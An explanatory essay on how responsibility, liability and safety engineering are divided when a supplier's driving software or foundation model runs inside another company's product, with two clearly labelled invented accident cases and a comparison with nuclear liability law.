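# Who answers for safety when one company's AI runs inside another company's product

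## How one company's AI comes to run in another's product

Companies that sell AI products often did not make the AI inside them. Carmakers license driving software from specialist developers. Hospitals, banks and small software firms build apps on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and let others use for a fee. If one of these products injures somebody, the seller may be unable to examine the part that failed, and the developer of that part may never have dealt with the customer.

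The supplier licenses its driving software or foundation model for use in someone else's product. The integrator, such as a carmaker or an app maker, builds that AI into a product and puts the product on the market. The operator runs the finished product as a service, as a robotaxi company runs its fleet. These are roles in a particular deal, and one company can hold more than one. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, supplies Volkswagen's robotaxi business. It also plans to run its own robotaxis in the United States, according to InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet*.

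Researchers call the wider web of such deals the AI supply chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat it as a network in which one company is "upstream" of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work. Starting from 36 foundation model developers, they used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations. They argue that responsibility fragments when many organisations jointly produce a system, and that mapping the links is a first step towards fixing this. They acknowledge that their map leaves out private deals. This is a serious gap for questions of liability, because the terms on data, updates and who pays for accidents are mostly in private contracts.

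### Levels of driving automation

Much of the law on driving software depends on what the human in the car is supposed to be doing. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts systems into six levels on roughly that basis. At Level 0, the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency, but the human does all the sustained driving. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, but the human watches the road throughout and remains the driver, so it counts as driver assistance however capable it looks. From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software perform the whole driving task within stated conditions, and SAE calls them an automated driving system (ADS). At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need a human to take over, because it can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Robotaxis with nobody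 at the wheel are Level 4. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a human could.

Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain, and they can be narrow. In December 2024, Germany's vehicle authority cleared Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system from Mercedes, for speeds up to 95 km/h. *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (Popa, 2026) lists Drive Pilot's conditions as the right-hand motorway lane, a vehicle ahead to follow, and a temperature above 4 degrees Celsius. Within those limits the driver could attend to something else. A Level 2 system that crosses a whole city is arguably more impressive, but its driver has to keep watching. The industry also uses "Level 2+" for advanced driver assistance, but SAE has no such level, and the driver's job is the same as at Level 2.

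### How carmakers and fleets obtain driving software

The most common arrangement is a licence. The supplier develops the "stack", the layers of software that turn sensor readings into steering and braking, and the carmaker connects it to the car's own computer, sensors and controls. The clearest case already in production is Volkswagen's work in China with XPeng, a Chinese electric carmaker. Carscoops' *Xpeng Wants Other Companies To Use Its Tech, Including Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports that the ID.UNYX 08, which Volkswagen began building in March 2026, uses XPeng's Level 2 system in place of Volkswagen's own. Volkswagen Group's *Milestone of "In China, for China"* credits the company's own Chinese development centre with leading technical validation and release, quality standards and the tuning of how the car drives.

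The partnership is growing. Volkswagen has since shown a second car made with XPeng, the ID.UNYX 09 (Bliźniuk, *Nowy Volkswagen to właściwie Xpeng. Elektrykiem dowodzi potężny chip AI*, 2026). Volkswagen will also be the first outside customer for XPeng's next driving model, according to TechNode's *Volkswagen becomes launch customer for XPeng's VLA 2.0 model* (2026). In October, a Volkswagen joint venture in Hefei obtained a licence that allows it only to test Level 3 driving on public roads (China Economic Review, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*, 2026). XPeng also sells cars in competition with Volkswagen and wants to supply other carmakers.

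Wayve, a London company, makes no cars. Wayve (2026) says that it licenses its "AI Driver" directly to carmakers, gives them tools to customise the driving model for each vehicle and brand, and runs the system entirely on the car's own computer. The version in the car is a compact model that Wayve derives from a much larger foundation model. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports supervised demonstrations of the same AI Driver in prototypes of two very different cars, a small Fiat and a Maserati SUV, both Stellantis brands. Sharing a model makes development cheaper, but a mistake in it could reach several brands at once. Whether that mistake causes dangerous driving may depend on each car's sensors and brakes.

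Mercedes signed a production agreement with Wayve in September 2026, with the first cars due within two years. Lambert (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, reports that Wayve has already fitted its software to Mercedes' hardware, operating system and map interfaces. Lambert also notes that the companies have given no SAE level, though they call the system driving assistance, which leaves the human responsible for watching the road. Mercedes also buys from the chipmaker Nvidia, which says its complete Level 2 driving software is in the new Mercedes CLA. Lambert counts three separate driving software stacks at Mercedes.

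Sometimes another company sits between the AI supplier and the carmaker. Leggett (2026), in *Valeo selected by Nissan as partner for ProPILOT*, reports that the French parts maker Valeo will combine Wayve's software with its own hardware and software for Nissan's next ProPILOT driver-assistance system. Volkswagen may adopt a similar split outside China. According to IT之家's *消息称Wayve将为大众供应自动驾驶解决方案* (2026), which relays a report from the German newspaper Donaukurier, Wayve would write the software and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, would fit it to hardware that Volkswagen develops with the engineering firm Bosch. An investigator trying to find out why such a car failed to brake might need records from all four companies.

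Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, provides driving systems to several Chinese carmakers. For some brands, such as Seres's Aito, it is more involved than most suppliers, helping to design the cars and selling them in its own shops. Tesla has offered its own driving system to other carmakers without success.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has mostly worked the other way round. It buys vehicles, adds its driving system and operates the fleet itself. Waymo says that under their agreement, Hyundai assembles IONIQ 5 cars in Georgia with power doors and backup hardware that takes over if the first set fails, and that the cars are then fitted with Waymo's technology and join its ride service. Waymo has a comparable arrangement with Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese group Geely, for a purpose-built electric van. Hyundai and Zeekr remain responsible for making sound vehicles, but Waymo writes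 the driving software, decides where it may drive and sees what it does each day, which is more control than one company has in most arrangements. Waymo may also become a supplier in the ordinary sense, since it has announced a preliminary agreement with Toyota that includes exploring the use of its technology in privately owned cars.

A ride-hailing platform can add another party. On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve began supervised autonomous rides in London. According to Wayve (2026), it provides the driving system for the car, a Ford Mustang Mach-E, while Uber handles booking, designed what riders see in the car and requires every autonomous vehicle on its network to meet Uber's safety guidelines. For the larger fleets planned later, Wayve expects carmakers to provide cars capable of Level 4 and Uber to own and operate them. Volkswagen's Moia, which uses Mobileye's technology, offers free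 rides in Hamburg in ID. Buzz vans with safety operators on board. *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (Popa, 2026) reports plans for American launches through Uber and the shuttle company Beep. According to *The VW ID. Buzz Is Getting A New Job As A Robotaxi* (Stumpf), the American developer May Mobility also intends to fit its own system to as many as 10,000 of the same vans, possibly for Uber or Lyft from 2028.

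### How app makers obtain foundation models

A foundation model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Who can inspect, change or stop the model depends a good deal on where the weights are stored.

Most app makers never hold the model's weights. They use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The app sends text to the supplier's servers, usually a user's question along with the app maker's instructions, and receives an answer. The supplier can see these requests and answers, although many suppliers delete them after a set period and some customers negotiate for no storage at all. The supplier generally cannot see what happens next, such as whether a nurse acted on the answer.

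An app maker can also reach a model through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, runs Anthropic's models on its own servers and sells access to its cloud customers. The requests then usually stay within the cloud company's systems, and the model's developer may learn very little about how a given customer uses it.

Other models run on the product itself. Liquid AI, an American developer of small models, is working with Mercedes on a voice assistant that runs in the car without a cloud connection. This helps privacy and lets the assistant work in tunnels, but the supplier receives no record of a bad answer unless the carmaker has arranged to collect one. In this respect, licensed driving software, which also runs on the car, is more like the voice assistant than a chatbot.

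Finally, with open weights, the developer publishes the model's numbers for anyone to download. The integrator can run the model on its own machines, retrain it and remove safety behaviour the developer put in. The developer can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the copies already in use or make anyone replace them.

The table gives the usual position under each arrangement. Contracts vary, and a product can combine arrangements. For example, a cloud company may host an open model, in which case it can switch off its own copy but no others.

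| Arrangement | Who holds the code or weights | Who holds the logs | Who controls the update channel | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving stack under licence (XPeng and Volkswagen) | Supplier keeps the source code; each car carries a working copy | Car and carmaker; supplier gets what the contract allows | Supplier writes the change; carmaker usually releases it | Driver, for one journey; carmaker, for the whole model line |
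| Developer runs its own fleet (Waymo with Hyundai) | Developer | Developer | Developer, apart from the basic vehicle's software | Developer |
| Shared ride service (Wayve, Uber and a carmaker) | Developer; each car carries a working copy | Developer has driving data; platform has trip data | Developer for the driving software, subject to the partners' agreement | Developer or fleet owner can ground cars; platform can stop sending them riders |
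| Model over an API | Supplier | Supplier, for a limited time; app maker keeps its own | Supplier for the model; app maker for the app | Supplier can cut access; app maker can withdraw the app |
| Model on a cloud company's servers | Developer and cloud company | Cloud company and app maker | Developer issues versions; cloud company offers them | Cloud company or app maker |
| Model on the device | Supplier; each device carries a copy | Device, and the integrator if it collects them | Integrator, using versions from the supplier | User or integrator |
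| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

Under a licence, the company that discovers a problem may be unable to fix it alone. A supplier that finds a flaw in its driving software may have to persuade the carmaker to release the repair, while a carmaker that sees a pattern of odd braking in its logs may be unable to read the code behind it. The logs also have commercial value because suppliers train on them. Nissan Insider's *Nissan and Wayve sign agreements to deliver next-generation driver assistance technology* says that both companies will learn from the cars on the road.

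### Regulation, liability and contract

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three things in law, and the same accident can produce a different answer to each.

A company owes its regulatory duties to the state. Depending on the product and country, it may have to get approval before sale, keep records, report incidents or recall faulty goods. These duties fall on whichever company fits a role defined in the rules, such as "manufacturer" or "provider". A regulator can fine that company or order a recall before anyone has been hurt, but it does not usually compensate people who are injured.

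Liability law governs compensation. An injured person who sues in negligence has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and thereby caused the harm. This can be hard when a system learned its behaviour from data, because the fault may not come from a rule that an engineer wrote. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In European law, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

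If more than one company is liable, the court has to decide each company's share. Suppose a court holds a carmaker 70% responsible for a £1 million loss and its software supplier 30%. Under joint and several liability, the injured person may collect the full £1 million from either company, and whichever pays can then pursue the other for its share. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the carmaker bears the supplier's £300,000. The injured person bears that loss instead where each company is liable only for its own share.

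The companies can divide the cost by contract, typically through an indemnity, which is a promise by one company to cover the other's losses or legal claims. If the supplier in this example had given the carmaker a full indemnity, the carmaker could pay the £1 million and recover all of it, as long as the supplier had the money. The injured person isn't a party to that contract, so the indemnity doesn't reduce their claim, and the regulator can still act against the company responsible under the rules.

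### Two invented accidents

Two imaginary cases will serve to test the rules. Neither has a fixed country, so that each can be tried under different laws.

In the lorry crash, a carmaker sells a car with a Level 3 motorway system that runs driving software licensed from a supplier. Drivers have complained that the car brakes for no reason under bridges, so the supplier writes an update that gives less weight to radar echoes from stationary objects and relies more on the cameras. The update works well on the supplier's test cars. The carmaker runs its standard tests, which don't include a stopped lorry in low sun, and sends the update to its customers over the air. A week later, a customer is reading email at 90 km/h, with the system properly engaged, when the car approaches a lorry that has broken down in its lane. This model's camera sits lower than the one on the supplier's test cars, glare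 washes out its image, and the software discounts the radar echo. The car hits the lorry without braking, injuring its own driver and the lorry driver, who was putting out a warning triangle. The carmaker holds the full recording. The supplier automatically receives only clips that its software marks as unusual, and the software marked none because it never registered an obstacle.

In the clinic case, a small software firm sells clinics an app that calculates doses of medicine. The app sends each patient's details over an API to a foundation model run by a large supplier. Under the supplier's terms, customers must have a professional check any medical output. A clinic imports old records with weights in pounds, and the app sends the model the numbers without the unit. When a unit was missing, the model used to return a request for it. Two weeks earlier, the supplier replaced the model with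 a newer version under the same name, which usually treats such weights as kilograms. A child weighing 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms, needs an antibiotic at 7 milligrams per kilogram, which comes to 140 milligrams. The app displays 308 milligrams. A busy nurse gives that dose, and the child suffers kidney damage. The supplier's logs contain the number 44 and the model's answer, but no record of the harm. The software firm has the app's records, and only the clinic knows what happened to the child.

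## What accountability means when control is divided

A company is accountable for an accident if it has to explain its part to somebody who can act on the explanation. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes this as a relationship between an actor, which gives an account of its conduct, and a forum, such as a court or regulator, which weighs the account and may impose consequences. After the lorry crash, a vehicle regulator might ask the carmaker why its tests included no stopped lorry in low sun, and then order a recall. If the regulator could only ask questions, the carmaker would not be accountable to it in this sense. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that any such arrangement also has to settle who answers, for what, to whom and in which circumstances.

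Causal responsibility is a matter of fact. The supplier's update, the low camera, the carmaker's thin testing and the lorry's breakdown all helped cause the crash, though the breakdown may be nobody's fault. Blame is a moral judgement, made after the event, that somebody should have acted differently. Accountability is a duty to answer, and it exists before anything goes wrong. For this reason, *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) treats accountability as a forward-looking idea that can have backward-looking consequences, such as punishment.

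Legal liability determines who must pay. Under strict liability, a company can owe money without being at fault, and it can often pay without explaining anything. If the carmaker settles the lorry driver's claim confidentially, it has met its liability, but the supplier may keep sending the same update to other brands.

### Seeing, changing and stopping

Control over an AI product consists of several powers. A company may be able to see what the system did by checking logs or recordings. It may be able to change the system by retraining the model or rewriting the code around it. It may also be able to stop it by cutting off access, withdrawing the product or refusing to release an update.

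Each power is less useful without the others. A supplier that can change its software but can't see the crash recording has to guess what to fix. Stopping a system takes the least understanding, since a company can switch off something it can't explain, but doing so also shuts down the whole product.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators usually assume the company they regulate both knows the risks and can control them. It cites the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible company has knowledge and control at the same time. In the lorry crash, the knowledge was divided between the supplier, which knew how the update treated radar echoes, and the carmaker, which knew where it had put the camera.

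### Many hands and short sight

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "many hands" problem to computing. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Inside a single company, the employer can answer for all its programmers as a fallback, so a court needn't work out which of them made the mistake. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI services weaken this fallback because several organisations each control their own component while the product is running, and typically none controls the whole.

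*No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains that cross company boundaries as one of nine conditions under which AI accountability is unattainable. That seems too strong, because a legislature can decide in advance which company must answer for an accident, whatever its cause. It is much harder to trace the harm back to whoever could have prevented it.

One reason is that a company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little about the rest of its supply chain. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". In the clinic case, the model supplier knows the software firm, which is its customer, but may not know which clinics use the app. The clinic may not know that the app depends on an outside model, let alone that the supplier replaced it two weeks earlier.

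A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a language model along with each user's question. *Position is Power* (2025) explains that several companies in a chain can each add one, and that each can see only its own. A model's answer may therefore depend on a combination of instructions that nobody has read in full.

Divided control makes laws that rely on risk assessment harder to apply. To assess the clinic app properly, somebody would need to know both how the supplier trained and tested the model and how nurses use the app. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both, and they doubt that risk management is the right approach. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that one company can retrain a general-purpose model without knowing how another built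 it, and the original developer may not know what the retraining is for. They want regulators to examine the whole "risk chain" of a particular use.

The pessimism fits foundation models better than driving software. A driving supplier has few customers and adapts its software to each one's hardware, so it can learn a lot about the car. A model supplier with thousands of customers can ask them what they are building, much as banks have to check on their customers, and can monitor requests for misuse. Cobbe and colleagues accept that both checks would help, but only for a step or two along the chain.

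### Somebody else's job

Some of this ignorance comes from the way engineers divide their work. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people with AI expertise in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, including employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but thought someone else should deal with it, usually someone at another point in the chain.

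One engineer, who built translation demonstrations from open-source parts, didn't take full responsibility for the framework because others had built it. He thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer turns the pipe into gun barrels. Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that a programmer can work on one without understanding the rest. The attitude is hard to change because modularity is ordinary good engineering.

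Some participants did act on their worries. One developer watched a prospective client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she could see that the system would report workers who took breaks. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. She may have been the only person to look at the data.

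The sample is small, and Widder and Nafus recruited partly through people they already knew. They also recorded what engineers believe, which may differ from what their employers do after an accident. Even so, the interviews suggest that a rule that simply tells everyone in the chain to act responsibly would probably achieve little.

If each company holds another responsible, the blame can fall on whichever person was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the automated system, because a person with limited control over it takes the blame.

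One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made an error, but the designers had given them no gauge for the water level, and the managers had ignored a clogging problem for weeks.

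Elish saw the same danger after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

The nurse in the clinic case could easily be the next person blamed. The supplier's terms require a professional to check medical output, and she was that professional, but she was busy and had no way of knowing that the model had changed. Still, Elish's idea doesn't excuse everyone nearby. A nurse who can see both a small child and a dose of 308 milligrams has some chance of noticing a mistake, while the model supplier could not see the child.

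### The argument that liability should follow control

A natural remedy is to make each company liable for what it controlled. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. Liability should help to prevent harm as well as pay for it.
2. The threat of liability can make a company more careful only if the company can discover a danger and do something about it.
3. It is unfair to make a company pay for a danger it could neither discover nor reduce, and doing so prevents nothing.
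4. In an AI supply chain, a court or regulator can find out which company had which powers over the fault.
5. So each company should be liable to the extent that it could have seen the danger, changed the system or stopped it.

Reed and colleagues take a similar view. They would allocate responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, although the regulated business that uses the AI would still answer first. Cobbe and colleagues add another reason, which is that AI suppliers often reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at any time while disclaiming liability for the results of its use. Nissenbaum made a similar complaint about software licences in the 1990s, but vendors then lost most of their control over a program once the customer had the disk. A supplier that offers its model through an API can change the product every day.

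The argument depends heavily on step 4, which *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) supports with confidence. Every machine-learning system starts with an objective that a human chose. Other people then choose the training data, the setting in which the model runs, the requests that users make and the monitoring afterwards. Hilbert would have courts trace these choices, grade each actor by how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the result, and divide liability to match. In the clinic case, this would make the supplier liable for replacing a model under an unchanged name, and the software firm liable for sending a weight without its unit. But Hilbert also lists four gaps in the scheme, including a large one for a theory about dividing liability, which is how much each party owes when many parties build one system.

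Some faults also belong to no single company. Reed and colleagues warn that a risk can arise from the way components interact, as in the lorry crash. The update worked with the supplier's camera, and the carmaker's camera had caused no known trouble with the old software. No company controlled a defective part, but the carmaker decided to combine the update with its own camera, which is one reason to start with the integrator.

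### When a company has only some of the powers

In the lorry crash, the supplier can write an update but cannot see the logs, which seems to give it a good excuse under step 3. However, it had agreed to see only the clips that its own software picked out. If courts excused companies for whatever they could not see, suppliers would have a reason to see less. Defenders of the control argument can answer that a company should be liable for what it *ought* to have found out, for example by asking for fuller logs or a test on this model of car. This is a fair answer if the supplier had enough bargaining power to get them, but a start-up selling to one of the world's largest carmakers may not have had any.

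A carmaker that has the logs but cannot rewrite the software can still disable the system or refuse the next update. Its liability would begin once the logs gave it good reason to do either, even if no one had read them. But customers have paid for the system, and some will complain if the carmaker disables it on a suspicion.

The software firm in the clinic case couldn't alter the model, but it could have made the app reject any weight without a unit. A company's control over the rest of the product may matter more than its control over the AI.

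With open weights, anyone who downloads the model has all three powers over their own copy, but nobody can withdraw everyone else's copies. The control argument therefore puts most of the liability on the integrator. The developer remains answerable for the decision to publish, because it gave up control by publishing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) likewise suggests that when policymakers decide who should deal with a model's harms, they look at how the developer released it.

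A small integrator may have powers it doesn't know how to use. If the clinic app ran on an open model, the software firm could in theory retrain the model, but might employ nobody who knew how. If the model's developer then discovered the error with missing units, it could publish a warning, but the firms that could switch their copies off might never read it. A legal duty to warn would help a little.

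### The argument for one answerable company

To divide liability by control, someone must establish who controlled what. The companies hold most of the evidence, and each has a reason to blame the others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor records make it hard to find either the point of failure or the company able to repair it. The injured lorry driver is poorly equipped to argue about how much weight software should give to a radar echo. Under joint and several liability, the driver would not have to work out each company's share, but would still have to prove that at least one of them was liable.

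Channelling is meant to avoid this by having the law name one company to answer to outsiders, whatever the cause of the harm. That company can try to recover the money from the others later. Britain's regulation of self-driving vehicles makes a single company answerable. In the United States, according to a review in Jotwell, which publishes short reviews of legal scholarship, the many hands problem has already prompted calls for strict liability or "enterprise liability", which places the cost of harm on the business as a whole.

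Nuclear power is the best-developed precedent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) recounts that private companies in the 1950s wanted assurance that they would not face losses beyond their resources. European governments responded with a treaty in 1960. Its current text is in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022). Under the convention, the operator of a nuclear plant is strictly liable for the damage from an accident there. Injured people can claim only from the operator or, where national law allows, directly from its insurer. They cannot sue the company that supplied a defective valve, even if the valve caused the whole accident. The operator's liability must be at least €700 million per accident, with lower minimums for less dangerous sites, and the operator must hold insurance or other financial security.

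The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the official explanation of the treaty, gives two main reasons for channelling liability to one company, the operator. First, it lets insurers concentrate their limited capacity on that company. Otherwise, every builder and parts maker would need its own cover against a nuclear accident, which would be hard to get. Second, it avoids long rounds of lawsuits and countersuits over who was legally liable.

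Under the Paris Convention, however, an operator that has paid the victims ordinarily cannot recover the money from its suppliers, because they would then have to insure against a loss that the operator's policy already covers. It can recover only from an individual who meant to cause the damage, though not from that person's employer, or from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it. American law has a similar effect. People can in principle sue other companies, but the operator's insurance pays for them. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also caps total liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain.

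India's 2010 nuclear liability law channelled liability to the operator, which had to pay first but could then recover from a supplier if defective equipment had caused the accident, as PRS India's *Summary SHANTI Bill 2025* explains. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes suppliers' open-ended exposure as a key factor in foreign reactor makers' reluctance to enter the country. An insurance pool launched in 2015 didn't persuade them, partly because of its cost, according to CSIS's *Back in Play*. India's 2025 Act removed the right to recover for defective equipment unless the contract provides for it.

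If these rules applied to the lorry crash, with the carmaker as the operator, the carmaker would pay the lorry driver under both. Under the Paris rules, the supplier would owe nothing unless its licence required it to pay. Under India's 2010 rule, the carmaker could try to recover its money by proving that the update was defective. If liability instead depended on who had control, the lorry driver might have to sue both companies and wait while their experts argued about the camera.

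### How far the nuclear precedent goes

Critics of channelling object that it frees everyone but the operator from liability. *Channelling of Nuclear Third Party Liability towards the Operator* notes that suppliers, subcontractors and consultants are not liable, whatever they contributed to an accident, and asks whether nuclear architects and engineers should be liable too. Rathore (2026), in *Shared Liability*, objects to India's change to its law because the old law gave suppliers a financial reason to make safe equipment.

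Defenders can reply that the operator has a strong incentive to choose its suppliers carefully, inspect their work and negotiate a right to recover. This is plausible for a utility buying a reactor, but much less so for a small app maker, which usually has to accept the model supplier's standard terms, disclaimers included. If the law made the app maker answer alone and left recovery to contract, the supplier might pay nothing for its part in the clinic accident. A right of recovery that suppliers could not contract out of would help, but India's experience suggests that some would then refuse to sell.

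The nuclear comparison is also weaker for everyday accidents. The Paris Convention is meant for exceptional risks. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, it excludes radioisotopes ready for use in medicine and industry because insurers cover those in the ordinary course of business. Most car crashes are closer to that kind of risk than to a reactor accident. *Catastrophic Liability* defends the comparison for the most advanced AI, where losses could exceed any company's ability to pay, but admits that the sources and likelihood of such losses can seem unclear. However, the aim of sparing injured people a long fight over fault applies just as well to an ordinary crash.

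Channelling liability to one party can also reflect who has control. The convention's drafters chose the operator partly because they thought it was in the best position to keep the plant safe. Waymo is in a similar position with its robotaxis. A carmaker using licensed software is less able to keep its cars safe, because it depends on the supplier to fix the software.

The software firm in the clinic case has little in common with a nuclear operator. If it alone were liable and could not pay for the child's care, the family would be worse off than if they could also sue the model supplier. The Paris Convention addresses this problem by requiring nuclear operators to arrange cover in advance. A similar rule for app makers would need insurers willing to sell the cover, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

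## Faults at the boundary between the AI and the product

Two parts can each work as their makers promise and still be dangerous together. Suppose a supplier promises that its software will detect a stopped vehicle from 65 metres away and start braking within half a second. At 90 km/h, a car covers 12.5 metres in that half second. The supplier's test car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared and needs another 45 metres, so it stops about 8 metres short of the vehicle. The carmaker fits the software to a heavier model that brakes at only 5 metres per second squared, as its specification states. That car needs 62.5 metres after the half second but has only 52.5, so it hits the vehicle at 36 km/h. Both parts pass their own tests, but the supplier assumed stronger brakes and nobody checked that assumption against the carmaker's specification.

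### How car engineers divide the work

The car industry's main standard for preventing such mistakes is ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning systems. A risk is unreasonable if society would find it unacceptable in the circumstances.

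Engineers start with the whole vehicle and list what could go wrong, such as a car braking hard for no reason on a motorway. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), they then consider how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. The answers determine how strict the precautions must be. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how engineers turn the hazards into safety goals and the goals into requirements, which they divide between hardware and software. They test in the opposite order, from single components up to the complete car. They check that the car meets its safety goals only at that last stage, which *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes as virtual and physical tests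 in realistic traffic.

A supplier that hopes to sell to several carmakers may not have a customer yet, so it can't begin with the whole vehicle. ISO 26262 lets it develop a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a plausible car, including what its sensors will deliver and how quickly its brakes will respond, and designs and tests its software for that car. It then gives the buyer a list of its assumptions, called the assumptions of use, which the carmaker has to compare with its real car. If an assumption doesn't hold, someone must change the software or the car, or show that the difference is harmless. In the braking example, the list would have included the assumed deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and an engineer could have spotted the problem in minutes.

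Once the supplier has a customer, the two companies draw up a development interface agreement. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the relevant part of ISO 26262 as "Interfaces within distributed developments". The agreement settles which company does each piece of safety work, what evidence it hands over and who reviews the results. But it can only require the companies to exchange information that somebody realised the other side would need.

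A car can also hurt people when nothing in it has malfunctioned. For example, a working camera may produce a useless image when it faces the sun. ISO 26262 leaves such cases out, so the industry wrote a companion standard, ISO 21448, on what it calls the safety of the intended functionality. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), the standard was meant to address limits on performance and systems that have too poor a picture of their surroundings. Engineers who follow it look for conditions that could expose a weakness, such as low sun or an oddly shaped trailer, and for foreseeable misuse, such as a driver dozing at Level 2. They reduce the dangers they know about and keep testing to find others.

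European law draws the same distinction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, separates functional safety from "operational safety", meaning safety from hazards that arise without a system fault. Its examples of critical situations include low sunlight glaring into cameras. Level 3 motorway systems like the one in the lorry crash come under a separate United Nations regulation, but the hazard is predictable.

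### What a supplier's safety case depends on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO 26262 allows a safety case for a complete system or for one element of it, so the supplier and the carmaker may each have one. The supplier argues that its software drives safely provided the rest of the car behaves as assumed, and the carmaker has to show that the car does behave that way.

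Software that learned from one camera's images may do worse with a camera that sits lower, has a narrower view or collects more dirt. The software also depends on how the brakes and steering respond, including which command the car follows if two systems try to brake at once. At Level 2, the supplier relies on the driver to catch the software's mistakes, but the carmaker usually chooses the cabin camera and the warnings that keep the driver watching. The supplier's evidence covers only certain roads, speeds and weather, called the operational design domain, so its safety case doesn't apply where the carmaker enables the system outside them.

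An approval authority therefore needs to see both the AI and the product it runs in. The European Commission's rules require the manufacturer's file to describe the sensors, how they are installed on the vehicle, and the actuators, which turn commands into steering and braking. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone* suggests that an assessor could also ask whether the manufacturer has considered how people will actually use the product, and whether the supplier has considered how its component fits into that product. Following a standard's methods for finding assumptions doesn't prove that the list is complete.

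Engineers have ways to make the list of assumptions longer and keep it current. *ATRIUM* (2017) describes a procedure, tried at the lorry maker Scania, for recording each assumption about a vehicle's design and the reasons for it. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), researchers working with the parts maker Continental applied a hazard analysis that treats the car as a set of controllers sending commands and receiving feedback. This can reveal a dangerous combination of commands even if every component works. Neither method can find everything, and learned software makes the job harder because a supplier may not know which details of an image its neural network relies on, so it can't list them all as assumptions of use.

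### The lorry crash as a chain of assumptions

The update in the lorry crash depended on four assumptions:

1. Most radar echoes from stationary objects on a motorway come from harmless things such as bridges.
2. If a real obstacle is in the lane, a camera like the one on the supplier's test cars will show it, even in low sun.
3. The camera on the customer's car gives an equally good image.
4. If the software finds no obstacle, the driver doesn't need to take over.

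The supplier's beliefs about bridges and its own cameras were reasonable, but the lower camera on the customer's car did not perform as well in glare as the supplier's. That left the car with no protection, because software that detects no obstacle does not prompt a Level 3 driver to take over.

No component malfunctioned. The camera met its specification, the radar returned an accurate echo, and the software gave that echo the weight its designers had chosen. The weakness may have existed since the carmaker chose the camera's position, but the old software probably hid it by giving the radar more weight.

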